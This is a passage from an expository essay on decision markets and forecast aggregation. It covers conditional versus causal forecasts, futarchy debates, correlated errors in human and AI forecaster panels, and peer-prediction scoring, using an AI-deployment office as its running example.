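Suppose the office will publish its test result the day before it decides. The later forecast for deployment will be 4.5% if there is no flag and 27.5% if there is one. Experts who predict the later forecast should give the average, weighted by the chance of each result, which is 10%. But nobody will be scored on the 27.5%. Alexander's method avoids this problem only because each party keeps some chance of winning with or without oil. Alexander also notes that some facts may still be hidden on election eve, such as private optimism about the economy that influences votes before it appears in any statistics.

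### If the forecasts alone decide

Another approach is to keep the decision maker's private information out of the decision. Anders_H proposes that the decision maker commit absolutely to choosing based on market prices alone. If the office followed the experts' forecasts and ignored its own test, it might seem that the experts could learn nothing from its decision.

The blogger Dynomight argued in June 2025 that a conditional market's price can differ from the effect of a decision even when the decision depends only on that price, because each trader learns from the others. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, so its overall chance is 40%. A contract pays $1 on heads, but the organiser measures the coin first and refunds the price instead of flipping if the chance of heads is below 50%. The contract is worth 60 cents, because the organiser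 flips the coin only if its chance of heads is 60%. Now suppose the organiser doesn't measure the coin, but flips it only if the market price closes above 50 cents. If the other traders know something about the coin, a high closing price is evidence that its chance of heads is 60%, so a trader should still bid more than 40 cents.

Dynomight's second example shows that the market can also rank two options wrongly. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price when the market closes, and refund all bets on the other. Coin A has the better odds of heads, but a trader will pay more for B if other traders might find out which way B always lands. If it always lands heads, they will bid it up and she will win. If it always lands tails,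 they will bid it down and she will get her money back.

The chance that somebody finds out doesn't need to be large. Call it r, and suppose that the organiser flips coin B if nobody does. The organiser then cancels the B contract only if traders discover that the coin always lands tails, which has probability 0.41r. The contract pays $1 with probability 0.59, so its break-even price is

0.59 / (1 − 0.41r).

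This exceeds 60 cents once r is above about 4%. If r is one half, it is 74 cents.

A reader replied that Dynomight's reasoning doesn't apply to anyone whose own bid determines which option wins. Suppose a trader still thinks the bent coin has a 40% chance of heads, but accidentally pushes its price from 40 to 51 cents five minutes before the close. She caused the high price herself, so she shouldn't take it as a sign that somebody has measured the coin, and she should sell. On this view, traders should push an option into first place only if they believe it is the better one, so prices may be wrong for options that look unlikely to win, but the market should still pick the best.

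Dynomight accepts that a trader who knows she will be the last to bid has a reason to bid honestly. But if honest bidding is profitable only then, traders may all wait until the last moment, in which case earlier prices will not help them share what they know. The formula is consistent with both arguments. With r at zero, coin B is worth 59 cents and the ranking is correct, so the mistake comes entirely from what traders expect others to learn before the close.

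### The theorem on payouts

Dynomight also proved that changing the payout cannot make traders bid their true beliefs. A trader pays x for a contract, the market closes at price y, and the outcome is z. The organiser can choose any payout f(x, y, z), but must refund x if the closing price is below some threshold c. The trader's expected payout is

x · P(y < c) + P(y ≥ c) · E[f(x, y, z) | y ≥ c].

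Suppose two traders agree on the chance that the price reaches c and on the chances of every price and outcome if it does, and disagree only about what the outcome would be if the price fell short of c. Both terms are then the same for the two traders whatever f is, so they will pay the same price for the contract even though their overall expectations of z differ.

The first version of the proof assumed only that the two traders expected the same average outcome if the price reached the threshold c. Baram Sosis pointed out in the comments that this isn't enough. Two traders can agree on the average but disagree about how outcomes vary with price, and a payout that depends on both price and outcome could then be worth more to one of them. Dynomight corrected the theorem by requiring the traders to agree on the joint distribution of price and outcome above the threshold.

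No payment could elicit a forecast for a branch that nobody observes, and the same problem arises when the office voids payments after its private test flags a system. Suppose two experts agree that 76% of systems will pass the test and that those systems carry a 4.5% risk. One expert thinks flagged systems carry a 27.5% risk, while the other thinks the test is worthless and that every system carries a 4.5% risk. Their causal forecasts are 10% and 4.5%, but the office cannot tell the experts apart using any payment that it voids after a flag.

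The theorem assumes that the organiser always cancels below the threshold, so it doesn't cover an organiser who uses a lottery to sometimes go ahead anyway. It also concerns whether forecasts are accurate, while a decision maker may only need them to rank the options correctly. One commenter argued that with two markets, the threshold for one is the price in the other, so traders' beliefs about both options still affect the choice. Dynomight thinks the proof extends to a threshold that varies, and uses the two-coin example to show that the ranking can also be wrong.

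### The coin market on Manifold

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money prediction site Manifold, turned the two-coin example into a real market in 2025. The published rules gave coin A a 60% chance of heads and coin B a 59% chance of being an always-heads coin. Twenty-four hours before the close, Bailey would reveal which kind of coin B was, then settle bets on whichever coin had the higher price and refund bets on the other.

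Traders soon pushed coin B to about 90%. Another user set up more markets based on the prices of the first two to try to correct the difference, but it remained. In this design r is 1, so the break-even price is $1, and traders came close to it.

Once coin B's nature was public, the market could no longer rank the coins wrongly, because a coin that always lands heads is better than one with a 60% chance of heads, and a coin that always lands tails is worse. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (Hanson, 2025) quotes Dynomight, who claimed to have been right about the prices but acknowledged that they "did reflect causality when the market closed". The experiment therefore confirmed that early prices can be badly biased, but it didn't produce a bad decision.

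Dynomight's answer was a variant in which nobody knows when the market will close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market immediately, a 2 reveals whether coin B always lands heads, and any other number leaves the market open for another day. The reveal and the close are equally likely to come first, so coin B should trade at about 74 cents until one of them happens. If the close comes first, the organiser flips coin B, although it is slightly less likely to land heads than the other coin, by one percentage point. The organiser would still flip coin B in that case if its chance of being an always-heads coin were only 43%, because its price would be just above 60 cents.

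Defenders of decision markets thought the coin market was too artificial to show much about real decisions, because it gave traders exact odds, scheduled a revelation about one option just before the choice, and let prices alone determine which bets would count. One defender compared the problem to gerrymandering in a republic, a real defect that careful design can limit. Manifold users then played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors in which the market chose their moves. Each round, traders bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played rock, paper or scissors, and Manifold played the move with the highest price. The opponent chose a move before each round's betting opened and could also bet until the last 12 hours. Manifold won 4–3, but a player who chose moves at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is hardly evidence that the market helped.

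### Hanson's account of decision selection bias

Robin Hanson has discussed this problem for decades under the name decision selection bias. His slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, list it as a potential problem. He calls governing by conditional markets futarchy.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson imagines a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Speculators know only that the company's value with the dismissal and its value without it, plotted as a point, fall inside an oval where every point is equally likely. The board knows the exact point. On average over the whole oval, the company is worth more with the dismissal. But speculators price each option by averaging only over the cases in which the board would choose it, and this makes the price higher for keeping the chief executive. Hanson built the example as a worst case, and calculates that for most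 other shapes of the oval the right option has the higher price.

On this account, the gap arises only if the decision is based on information that the prices don't reflect. Hanson therefore proposes letting the market make the decision, or letting people who know what the decision maker knows trade in it. The organiser should also announce exactly when the decision will happen and measure prices over a short period just before it. Shortly before that period begins, the organiser should pay more for information so that nobody holds it back. For the office, this would mean publishing its test result or allowing its testers to bet. But the testers may be the office's employees, with a stake in the decision that the payment doesn't offset.

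Hanson's last suggestion is to randomly reject about 5% of the proposals the market would otherwise approve. That should give good estimates of what happens without a change, but Hanson acknowledges that the estimates for adopting one may still be biased. In the office's case, the deployment forecast stays at 4.5%. The market would also have to count only the random rejections in this case, because 86% of the withheld systems would still be ones the test had flagged.

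*Futarchy's Minor Flaw* applies the account to the coins. Hanson agrees that the prices are biased in both versions and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. Hanson attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set a price but before somebody decides. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser should open a fresh market shortly before every moment when it might come, and let traders price waiting as a third choice alongside the two coins. No information can then arrive between the price and the choice, so coin B is worth 59 cents. Waiting may well be the best option. If the truth about coin B is sure to come out, waiting gives an 84% chance of heads, since the organiser can flip B if it always lands heads and A if it doesn't.

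The two sides agree on most of the mathematics. Dynomight argues that a decision made by the market does tell traders something, because each of them has different information and the closing price combines it. Hanson accepts that this biases earlier prices, but denies that information has to arrive between the final price and the decision. The reader who told the accidental bidder to sell denies that a trader can treat the market's outcome as caused by other people. In an exchange with Dynomight, Hanson declined to say whether decisions should use conditional or causal probabilities, and argued only that traders and decision makers should use the same kind. In the worked case, 4.5% is the right forecast for a decision made after a clean test, but not for one made before it.

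An office could follow Hanson's advice by setting a date after which it adds no evidence, giving all the experts everything collected by then, and using their forecasts to decide the next day. But it would be hard to ignore evidence that arrived overnight. No responsible office would deploy a system after a credible last-minute warning, and experts who know this will forecast the risk given that no warning came. The gap between that forecast and their causal forecast may be small. For example, if a late warning has a 2% chance and would raise the risk to 30%, an expert whose causal forecast is 10% should report 9.6%.

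### Can a market create its own gap?

An essay published in January 2026 argues that Hanson's remedies can't work because traders' own expectations create the gap between the conditional forecast and the effect. It describes futarchy as parasitic on the organisation it governs. Its main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in New York as a monument to prosperity, which everyone knows would be a waste of money. Traders expect the market to approve the statue only when the economy is strong, so they expect more prosperity if it is approved than if it is rejected, and their bets get it approved.

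In the essay's simple model, good and bad times are equally likely, and good times are worth 50 points more. Traders expect the market to approve the statue in 80% of good times and 20% of bad ones. Approval then means an 80% chance of good times, and rejection a 20% chance. That difference is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 points. If the statue causes a loss of 10 points, approval still looks 20 points better than rejection. The bias can also make a market reject a useful economic rescue package, because approving it would mean that traders expect a crisis.

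The essay argues that the belief that approval goes with good times can sustain itself even if it is arbitrary. A trader with private information about the economy can put her money on the branch she expects, instead of tying up half of it in bets that the organiser will refund. She profits from the shared belief, while the organisation pays for the statue. The essay also rejects lotteries, arguing that deciding 5% of cases by coin toss weakens the correlation by only 5%, though this objection applies to markets that don't divide the payoff by the odds.

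The model's weakness is that it assumes the correlation between approval and good times instead of deriving it from how people trade. If the decision depends only on closing prices, and traders can see those prices as they make their final bets, approval gives them no further news about the economy. The essay's reply, which repeats Dynomight's point, is that other traders may always know something the prices don't yet show. Hanson's short, well-announced trading period should reduce this problem, though probably not eliminate it. The essay also concedes that the bias shrinks when all traders know the same things, but adds that an organisation then has little need for a market.

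Some suggestive evidence comes from Ford, which in the mid-2000s asked employees to bet on whether customers would like possible new car features if the company tested them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that prices for unpopular features were much too high. The essay suggests that employees expected Ford to test a feature only if managers had some reason to like it. But Ford didn't show every feature to customers, and it may have cancelled the bets on the features it didn't show instead of settling them at zero. Prices that looked too optimistic in the records may therefore have been reasonable to traders who expected refunds.

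### Asking an AI forecaster for the effect

The selection gap can be very large when a decision is unlikely. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports forecasts from the AI model Claude Opus 5 about a US legislative pause on training the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026. The model put the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damage at 62% if the pause passed and 8% if it didn't. It gave the pause only a 1.5% chance of passing, explaining that a hostile government would pass one only after some great shock, which would make a disaster likely anyway. A policymaker who saw only the 62% and 8% could easily mistake them for a reason to oppose the pause. Together, the two forecasts imply an overall risk of 8.8%. If a pause had no effect on the risk, the causal forecast under a pause would also be 8.8%, and the selection gap would be 53 percentage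 points.

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, tries to get causal forecasts by changing the question. It gives its forecaster the possible actions and tells it to imagine being in the room with the decision maker, as an adviser who will influence the choice. The forecaster must treat each action as a separate hypothetical and allow for other people's reactions. This is useful for the no-deployment forecast because the forecaster is explicitly told not to assume that everyone else will behave the same way in every branch. The user can add context where the default doesn't fit, for example that a donation will be anonymous and so won't attract other donors.

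FutureSearch says the method requires a specific person who is making the decision and supplies the relevant context, and a decision that is soon and hard to reverse. If a committee is deciding, or the choice is a year away, the forecaster starts reasoning about what would lead to each decision instead of what would follow from it. Grantmaking fits these conditions well, since one funder decides on an application within a few weeks and can't take the money back.

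Deploying an AI system fits them less well. Several people, including a board, may have to approve it, and a company can later withdraw a system it runs on its own servers. Supplying the context would mean giving the forecaster the private test result, which is also Hanson's remedy. In the worked case, that would close the gap without any special instructions. If the office withheld the result, the instructions would probably still help, because a forecaster that ignored the reasons for the decision would answer 10% instead of 4.5%.

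FutureSearch calls its approach practical rather than theoretical, and says that it has no general solution and did not fix the legislative pause example. Its evidence for the causal forecasts is that the forecaster's reasoning looks like that of a good human adviser. It also cites the forecaster's track record, but that can only cover questions with known answers, so it doesn't establish that the forecasts for the rejected option were right.

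## What it means for experts to share evidence

An office that can't check a forecast against an outcome may be reassured when experts agree. If five experts all put the risk without deployment at 4%, that figure seems more reliable than one expert's 4%, but how much more reliable depends on why they agree.

### Two reasons why experts agree

People who know something about a question tend to agree because they are responding to the same facts. In the earlier example, a safety test flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, and the system has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If two experts each run their own version of the test, each has a 24% chance of seeing a flag. If their results were unrelated, both would see one 5.8% of the time (0.24²). Instead, both see one 13.6% of the time (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.1²), because a dangerous system tends to set off both tests.

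This agreement is good evidence. If the system is dangerous, the second expert has an 80% chance of a flag whether or not the first expert saw one. If it is safe, her chance is 10% either way. This is conditional independence. Two signals s₁ and s₂ have it if, for each possible truth T,

P(s₁, s₂ | T) = P(s₁ | T) · P(s₂ | T).

Now suppose only the first expert runs a test and the second reads her result. The equation no longer holds, because for a dangerous system the left side is 80% and the right side is 64%.

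| | Two separate tests | One test that both experts read |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts see a flag | 13.6% | 24% |
| The experts disagree | 20.8% | 0% |
| Chance that the system is dangerous after two flags | 94% | 67% |

The experts who share a test never disagree, but their agreement tells the office no more than one test would.

### Where dependence comes from

The most obvious source is a document that everybody reads, like the flawed evaluation that led five experts to forecast 4%.

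Experts who have read nothing in common can still make the same mistake if they use the same method. Two experts who extrapolate from past cyberattacks, for example, might both miss attacks that only became possible this year. For AI models, shared training can have the same effect. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared language models before and after the stage of training that teaches them to favour preferred answers. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation between the errors of repeated runs from 0.56 to 0.80 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The test questions concern popular misconceptions, which may inflate all four figures, but the questions were the same before and after.

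Imitation is a third source of dependence. An expert who sees a colleague's forecast may move towards it without learning anything new. The office can prevent this by collecting sealed forecasts, but the other kinds of dependence will remain. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes language models that give trading signals and never communicate, yet "they still agree".

Discussion can make shared error harder to see. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had teams of models estimate quantities and then revise their answers after seeing one another's. Three rounds of discussion reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but barely changed the error its members shared.

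Finally, experts may start from a common prior, for example that serious incidents happen in 10% of years. A common prior doesn't violate conditional independence, because it isn't a signal about the year being forecast. But every expert's forecast includes it, so an office that combines the forecasts can count it more than once.

### Counting one report twice

Suppose two experts each start by giving an incident a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. Both then read a report of strength 4, meaning its findings are four times as likely in a year that will have an incident as in one that won't. Each multiplies her odds by 4, gets 4 to 9, and tells the office that the probability is 4/13, or about 31%.

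An office that treats these forecasts as independent will multiply the prior odds by 4 twice and get 16 to 9, or 64%. But there is only one report, so the right answer is still 31%. With five readers, the same mistake would give more than 99%.

Averaging the forecasts avoids this error but can cause the opposite one. If each expert had found a separate report of strength 4, the right answer would be 64%, and the average would still be 31%. The office receives two forecasts of 31% in either case, so it can't tell from them which answer is right. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) uses this kind of ambiguity in its proofs, which construct different patterns of evidence under which each expert says 25% a quarter of the time and 75% otherwise.

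Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. Suppose both experts read the shared report, and each also finds private evidence of strength 2. Each now has odds of 8 to 9 and says 47%. Together they have evidence of strength 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, so the right answer is 64%. Averaging gives 47%, and treating the forecasts as independent gives 88%. To get 64%, the office has to multiply the experts' odds and divide by the odds that either would have given from the shared information alone:

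(8/9 × 8/9) ÷ 4/9 = 16/9.

So besides the two forecasts, the office needs to know what the experts would have said if they had seen only what they share.

### The effective number of experts

Across many questions, a single number can summarise how much experts' errors overlap. Suppose each of n forecasts has an error with mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a model of this kind for AI systems, with one factor that they all share and separate noise for each. Applied to forecasts, the error of expert i is

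σ(√r · U + √(1 − r) · ξᵢ),

where U is the same for everyone, ξᵢ is hers alone, and each has variance 1. Averaging the forecasts does nothing to U but divides the variance of the private noise by n. The variance of the average is therefore

σ²[r + (1 − r)/n] = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

An average of m independent forecasts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

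m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples. Twenty experts at r = 0.5 have an effective number of 20/10.5, or about 1.9. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many experts the office adds.

| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
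| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If each expert's forecast is typically off by 3 percentage points, the average of twenty independent forecasts is typically off by about 0.7 points. If the experts' errors are correlated at r = 0.5, the average is off by about 2.2 points, slightly more than the 2.1 points for two experts with entirely separate evidence. An office that already has one expert would therefore do slightly better to add a second with separate evidence than to add nineteen who share evidence to this degree.

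The formula assumes that all experts are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. It also leaves out any bias that pushes every forecast in the same direction on every question, which averaging cannot reduce.

### Panels of AI models

Adding another AI model to a panel costs little, so an office could easily have thirty forecasts that together are little more informative than one.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the overlap by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even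 when they had different makers and designs. If that pattern continues, replacing a panel's models with better ones will make each forecast more accurate but the panel less diverse.

Three studies from 2026 convert correlations like these into effective numbers:

| Study | Panel and task | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families, judging how one sentence relates to another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
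| Begin and colleagues | Ten copies of one model, questions about misconceptions | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | Ten agents from different model families, same questions | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Thirty copies of one model, estimates of quantities | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Thirty different models, same questions | 0.59 | 1.65 |

Some of this correlation arises because certain questions are hard for everyone. Kohli accounted for that by simulating judges who had the same error rates at each level of difficulty but voted independently. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, while the real one was right 72% of the time, barely better than its best member. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, though independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

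Adding more copies of the same model hardly improves accuracy. Begin and colleagues had copies trade in a simulated prediction market and found that going from 5 traders to 40 didn't make the market more accurate. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, a team of thirty copies typically had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's. If the copies had been unbiased and independent on each question, the error would have fallen by at least 74%. Both studies used fairly small models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

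Evidence from forecasting is less clear. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Three forecasters who correctly give an event a 10% chance will all be 90 points too low if it happens and 10 points too high if it doesn't. Their errors are perfectly correlated although nobody has made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 must come from the outcomes, so putting it straight into the formula would be wrong.

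Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, avoid this difficulty by asking which models improve a team. They tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team took two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% forecast earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the other could take its place. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others'. With so few questions, the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact scores.

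### Why Y(0) leaves no record

All these researchers could check forecasts against known outcomes. With enough resolved questions, anyone can calculate each forecaster's errors, see which forecasters repeat one another, and give those forecasters less weight.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) combined forecasts from 15 language models on questions from Manifold. A simple statistical model learned weights from 160 questions and used them to combine the forecasts on 94 later ones. Its Brier penalty was 0.241, against 0.313 for a plain average. This is a modest result in absolute terms, since a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The weights were larger for models whose errors were more independent of the group's and had almost no relation to individual accuracy, which shows how a record of past forecasts can reveal dependence.

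Under one-sided observation, the office has never seen Y(0), so it can't calculate the experts' errors for that branch, let alone their correlation.

A small spread among the forecasts doesn't show that they are accurate, because five forecasts between 3.8% and 4.2% could all contain the same flaw. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the copies' answers to any one question scattered around their own average almost independently, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. The correlation of 0.91 appeared only when the researchers compared errors across hundreds of questions. An office with a single question would see the scatter but not the error in the average.

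One can calculate an effective number without an answer key, but the result does not separate the two causes of agreement. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) counts five models as 1.6 independent evaluations, apparently based on how much their vote totals varied between packages. By that method, five models that were always right would count as one, because they would always agree.

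The office also cannot safely assume that its experts' errors are as correlated on questions about non-deployment as on questions about deployment, which do resolve. Its five experts might each have tested the system themselves but relied on the same analyst for what rivals would do if it stayed off the market. Their errors would then be nearly independent for the outcome with deployment, Y(1), and almost identical for the outcome without it, Y(0).

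### Asking what the others will say

Some methods try to separate shared from private information within a single question, without any track record. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask each expert for her own forecast and her estimate of the others' average forecast.

Their approach treats the risk as an unknown rate, like a coin's chance of landing heads, which each expert estimates from a sample. Palley (2016) notes in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* that the plain average is best if the samples are separate and equally good. Suppose instead that a large panel has read the flawed evaluation, which puts the risk without deployment at 4% when the true figure is 12%. Each expert also has private evidence, which points to 12% on average, and gives it the same weight as the evaluation, so the average forecast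 is 8%.

Each expert must now guess what her colleagues will say. She knows they have read the evaluation but not what else they have found, so her best guess about their private evidence is her own forecast. On average, the experts predict that their colleagues will say ½ × 4% + ½ × 8% = 6%. The actual forecasts average 2 points higher, so the office can infer that the private evidence supports a higher forecast and that the shared evaluation is holding the average down.

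Palley and Soll's correction, called pivoting, moves the average further in that direction. If w is the weight experts give their private evidence, f the average forecast and g the average prediction of others' forecasts, the best estimate is

f + (f − g)/w = 8% + 2%/0.5 = 12%.

The office usually doesn't know w. The cautious version, the minimal pivot, adds the gap once and gives 10%. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) adds it twice, which gives exactly 12% here because w is one half. Rilling proves that, in a large crowd, two is the largest multiple whose expected squared error is never higher than the plain average's, whatever proportion of people have private evidence and however good it is. On 12 datasets from tasks such as estimating calories and predicting basketball games, adding the gap twice beat the average every time and was the best of seven methods on eight of them.

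Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, ask the same extra question but use the answers to weight each expert individually. *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) also uses experts' expectations of one another's forecasts, because these can reveal how correlated their private signals are.

These methods amplify private evidence, so they only help if at least one expert has some. If the experts know nothing beyond the evaluation, they all forecast 4% and expect the others to do the same, so the gap is zero and the pivot stays at 4%. The correction is also weaker when the better-informed experts share a source. In one of the coin experiments that Rilling analyses, each informed participant saw different extra flips, and doubling the gap reduced the typical error from 12.8 to 9.4 percentage points. In another, the informed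 participants all saw the same extra flips, and doubling the gap reduced the error only from 9.3 to 8.5 points. These crowds had at least 46 people, but on a panel of five, a 2-point gap could easily be noise.

The office can pay for the second answer because it will see the other forecasts, but it has no outcome to score the first answer against. If it scores the first answer against colleagues' forecasts too, shared evidence affects the payments as well.

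Robust aggregation requires no extra information from the experts. It uses the rule with the best worst-case result when nobody knows how the sources are correlated. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) gives an example in which half of a group of patients have Covid and half have flu. A treatment is worth 30 points for a Covid patient and −20 for a flu patient. Of the Covid patients, 90% cough and 50% have a fever; of the flu patients, 50% cough and 10% have a fever. Nobody knows how often the two symptoms occur together.

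Treating everyone who coughs is worth 8.5 points per patient, and treating everyone with a fever is worth 6.5. Treating anyone with either symptom is worth 8.75 if the symptoms are independent within each disease, but only 7.5 if every feverish Covid patient also coughs and no flu patient has both symptoms. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that with two possible truths and two actions, no rule guarantees more than following the best single source. By this standard, an office that has to deploy or withhold a system that is either dangerous or safe should follow its best expert and ignore the rest.

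If the office has more options, it may need several experts, each for the choice she knows best. It might follow a security specialist on whether to release the system's coding tools and a biologist on whether to release its laboratory features. Either way, de Oliveira and colleagues assume that the decision maker knows how reliable each source is. The office has no outcomes for Y(0) from which to learn this, so it would have to choose its best expert by examining each expert's evidence and reasoning.

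## Scoring experts against each other when the outcome is missing

If the office withholds its system and can't see whether a hospital break-in followed, it can still score an expert's no-deployment forecast, q₀, against a colleague's reference report. The expert's pay can then depend on p₀, her real belief about that branch.

A reference report is available whichever branch the office chooses, so an expert can't improve her score by steering the decision. The office can also ask directly for the causal forecast, because scoring doesn't have to wait for a decision that might reveal information, and it can pay experts immediately. Lehmann notes that an expert paid after the quarter ends has a strong incentive to put the chance of her client's bankruptcy at zero, since she won't collect if it happens. A forecaster of global catastrophes is in a similar position. In *Improving Judgments of Existential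 Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose scoring such forecasts against those of other top forecasters.

The drawback is that an expert now scores highest by predicting her colleague's forecast, and her best prediction of it may differ from what she believes about break-ins.

### Paying for a match

The simplest scheme, output agreement, rewards two people when their answers match. Lehmann traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two players label the same picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species.

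The same incentive can lead investigators to hide rare warnings. Suppose two investigators separately check whether attackers could break into a hospital with the tools they already have. There is a 5% chance that a break-in would happen without the office's system. Each investigation finds a warning sign 80% of the time if a break-in would happen, and 10% of the time if it wouldn't. An investigator who finds a warning sign should put the risk at 30%, and one who finds nothing should put it at 1.2%. But even when one investigator finds a warning sign, there is only a 31% chance that her colleague found one too. If the office pays for a match, she is more likely to be paid if she says she found nothing.

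*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which paying experts for matching reports works. Whatever an expert has seen, her colleague must be more likely to have seen the same thing than anything else. For yes-or-no findings, that means a chance above 50%, so the 31% is too low.

### Predicting one answer from another

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005 to remove this bias towards common answers. The office asks each investigator only what she found. It uses her answer to calculate the probability that her colleague found a warning sign, which is 31% if she found one and 11% if she didn't. It then scores that probability against the colleague's report with a strictly proper scoring rule.

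If the investigator hides a warning sign, the office enters 11% on her behalf when she believes 31%. This costs her about $40 on average under the Brier payment. Inventing a warning sign costs her the same, so honesty is an equilibrium.

This works without conditional independence, as long as different findings lead an expert to different forecasts of her colleague's report, a condition called stochastic relevance. Suppose both investigations sometimes react to the same harmless quirk, and so raise a false alarm together in 2.9% of safe cases instead of 1%. An investigator with a warning sign then gives her colleague a 44% chance of having one, and an investigator without one gives 9%. The office can use those figures instead, and honest reporting is still best.

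The harder requirement is that the office must know all these probabilities, including the 5% chance of a break-in, which is close to what it wanted to ask. A later scheme, the peer truth serum, needs only the overall frequency of each answer. It pays for matching answers and divides the payment by the answer's frequency. In the example, 13.5% of investigations find a warning sign, so a match on "warning" pays 7.4 units and a match on "nothing" pays 1.2. An investigator with a warning sign expects 2.3 units for reporting it and 0.8 for hiding it. According to Zhang and colleagues, this scheme requires that an expert's colleague be most likely to give a particular answer when the expert has that answer too. With two possible answers, any positive correlation is enough.

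They also warn that such guarantees apply to average pay. An investigator who cares only about earning the top payment of 7.4 units, perhaps because it would win her another contract, does best by always reporting a warning sign, which raises her chance of earning it from 4% to 13.5%. The office can fix this by using each score to set her chance of winning a single prize in a lottery, although the payments then reflect the quality of her work less closely.

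Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets the missing probabilities from the experts. Each gives her own answer and predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. Her score for an answer is

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. She also earns a second score for predicting the shares accurately. The first score rewards answers that are more common than people expected.

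In a large panel of investigators like the two above, 80% report a warning sign if a break-in would happen. Their average prediction of that share is 25%, so reporting a sign scores ln(0.80/0.25), or about 1.17. If no break-in would happen, 10% report a sign against a predicted 12%, and reporting one scores −0.18. An investigator who has found a sign thinks there is a 30% chance that a break-in would happen, so she expects to score 0.22 if she reports the sign and −0.36 if she hides it.

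Prelec's guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium assumes a large panel whose members share a prior. It also assumes that their answers are independent given some underlying state, but that state need not be the truth about break-ins. If every expert relies partly on one flawed evaluation, the state can include the evaluation's contents. The experts may then report their views honestly, but those views will still contain the flaw.

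### A market that supplies its own answer

The methods so far collect separate answers, which the office must then combine. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, combine them in a market. Experts forecast one at a time, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the office closes the market with a fixed probability. It then uses the last forecast, r, as the answer key. An expert who moved the market from q′ to q earns

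r·ln(q/q′) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)).

The last k experts receive a flat fee instead.

The last forecaster knows the most, because she can work out the earlier experts' evidence from their forecasts. But she also relies on those forecasts, so an earlier expert might profit by misleading her. The k experts in between reduce that influence by adding evidence of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues show that the gap between an expert's own belief and what she expects the last forecast to be is at most

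¼·[(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)]·(1 − δ)ᵏ.

Here η is the smallest probability of any signal, and 1 − δ measures how much an expert's possible signals overlap between the two truths. For yes-or-no signals that are right 70% of the time, η is 0.3 and 1 − δ is 0.917. By this bound, keeping the gap below one percentage point takes 45 later experts.

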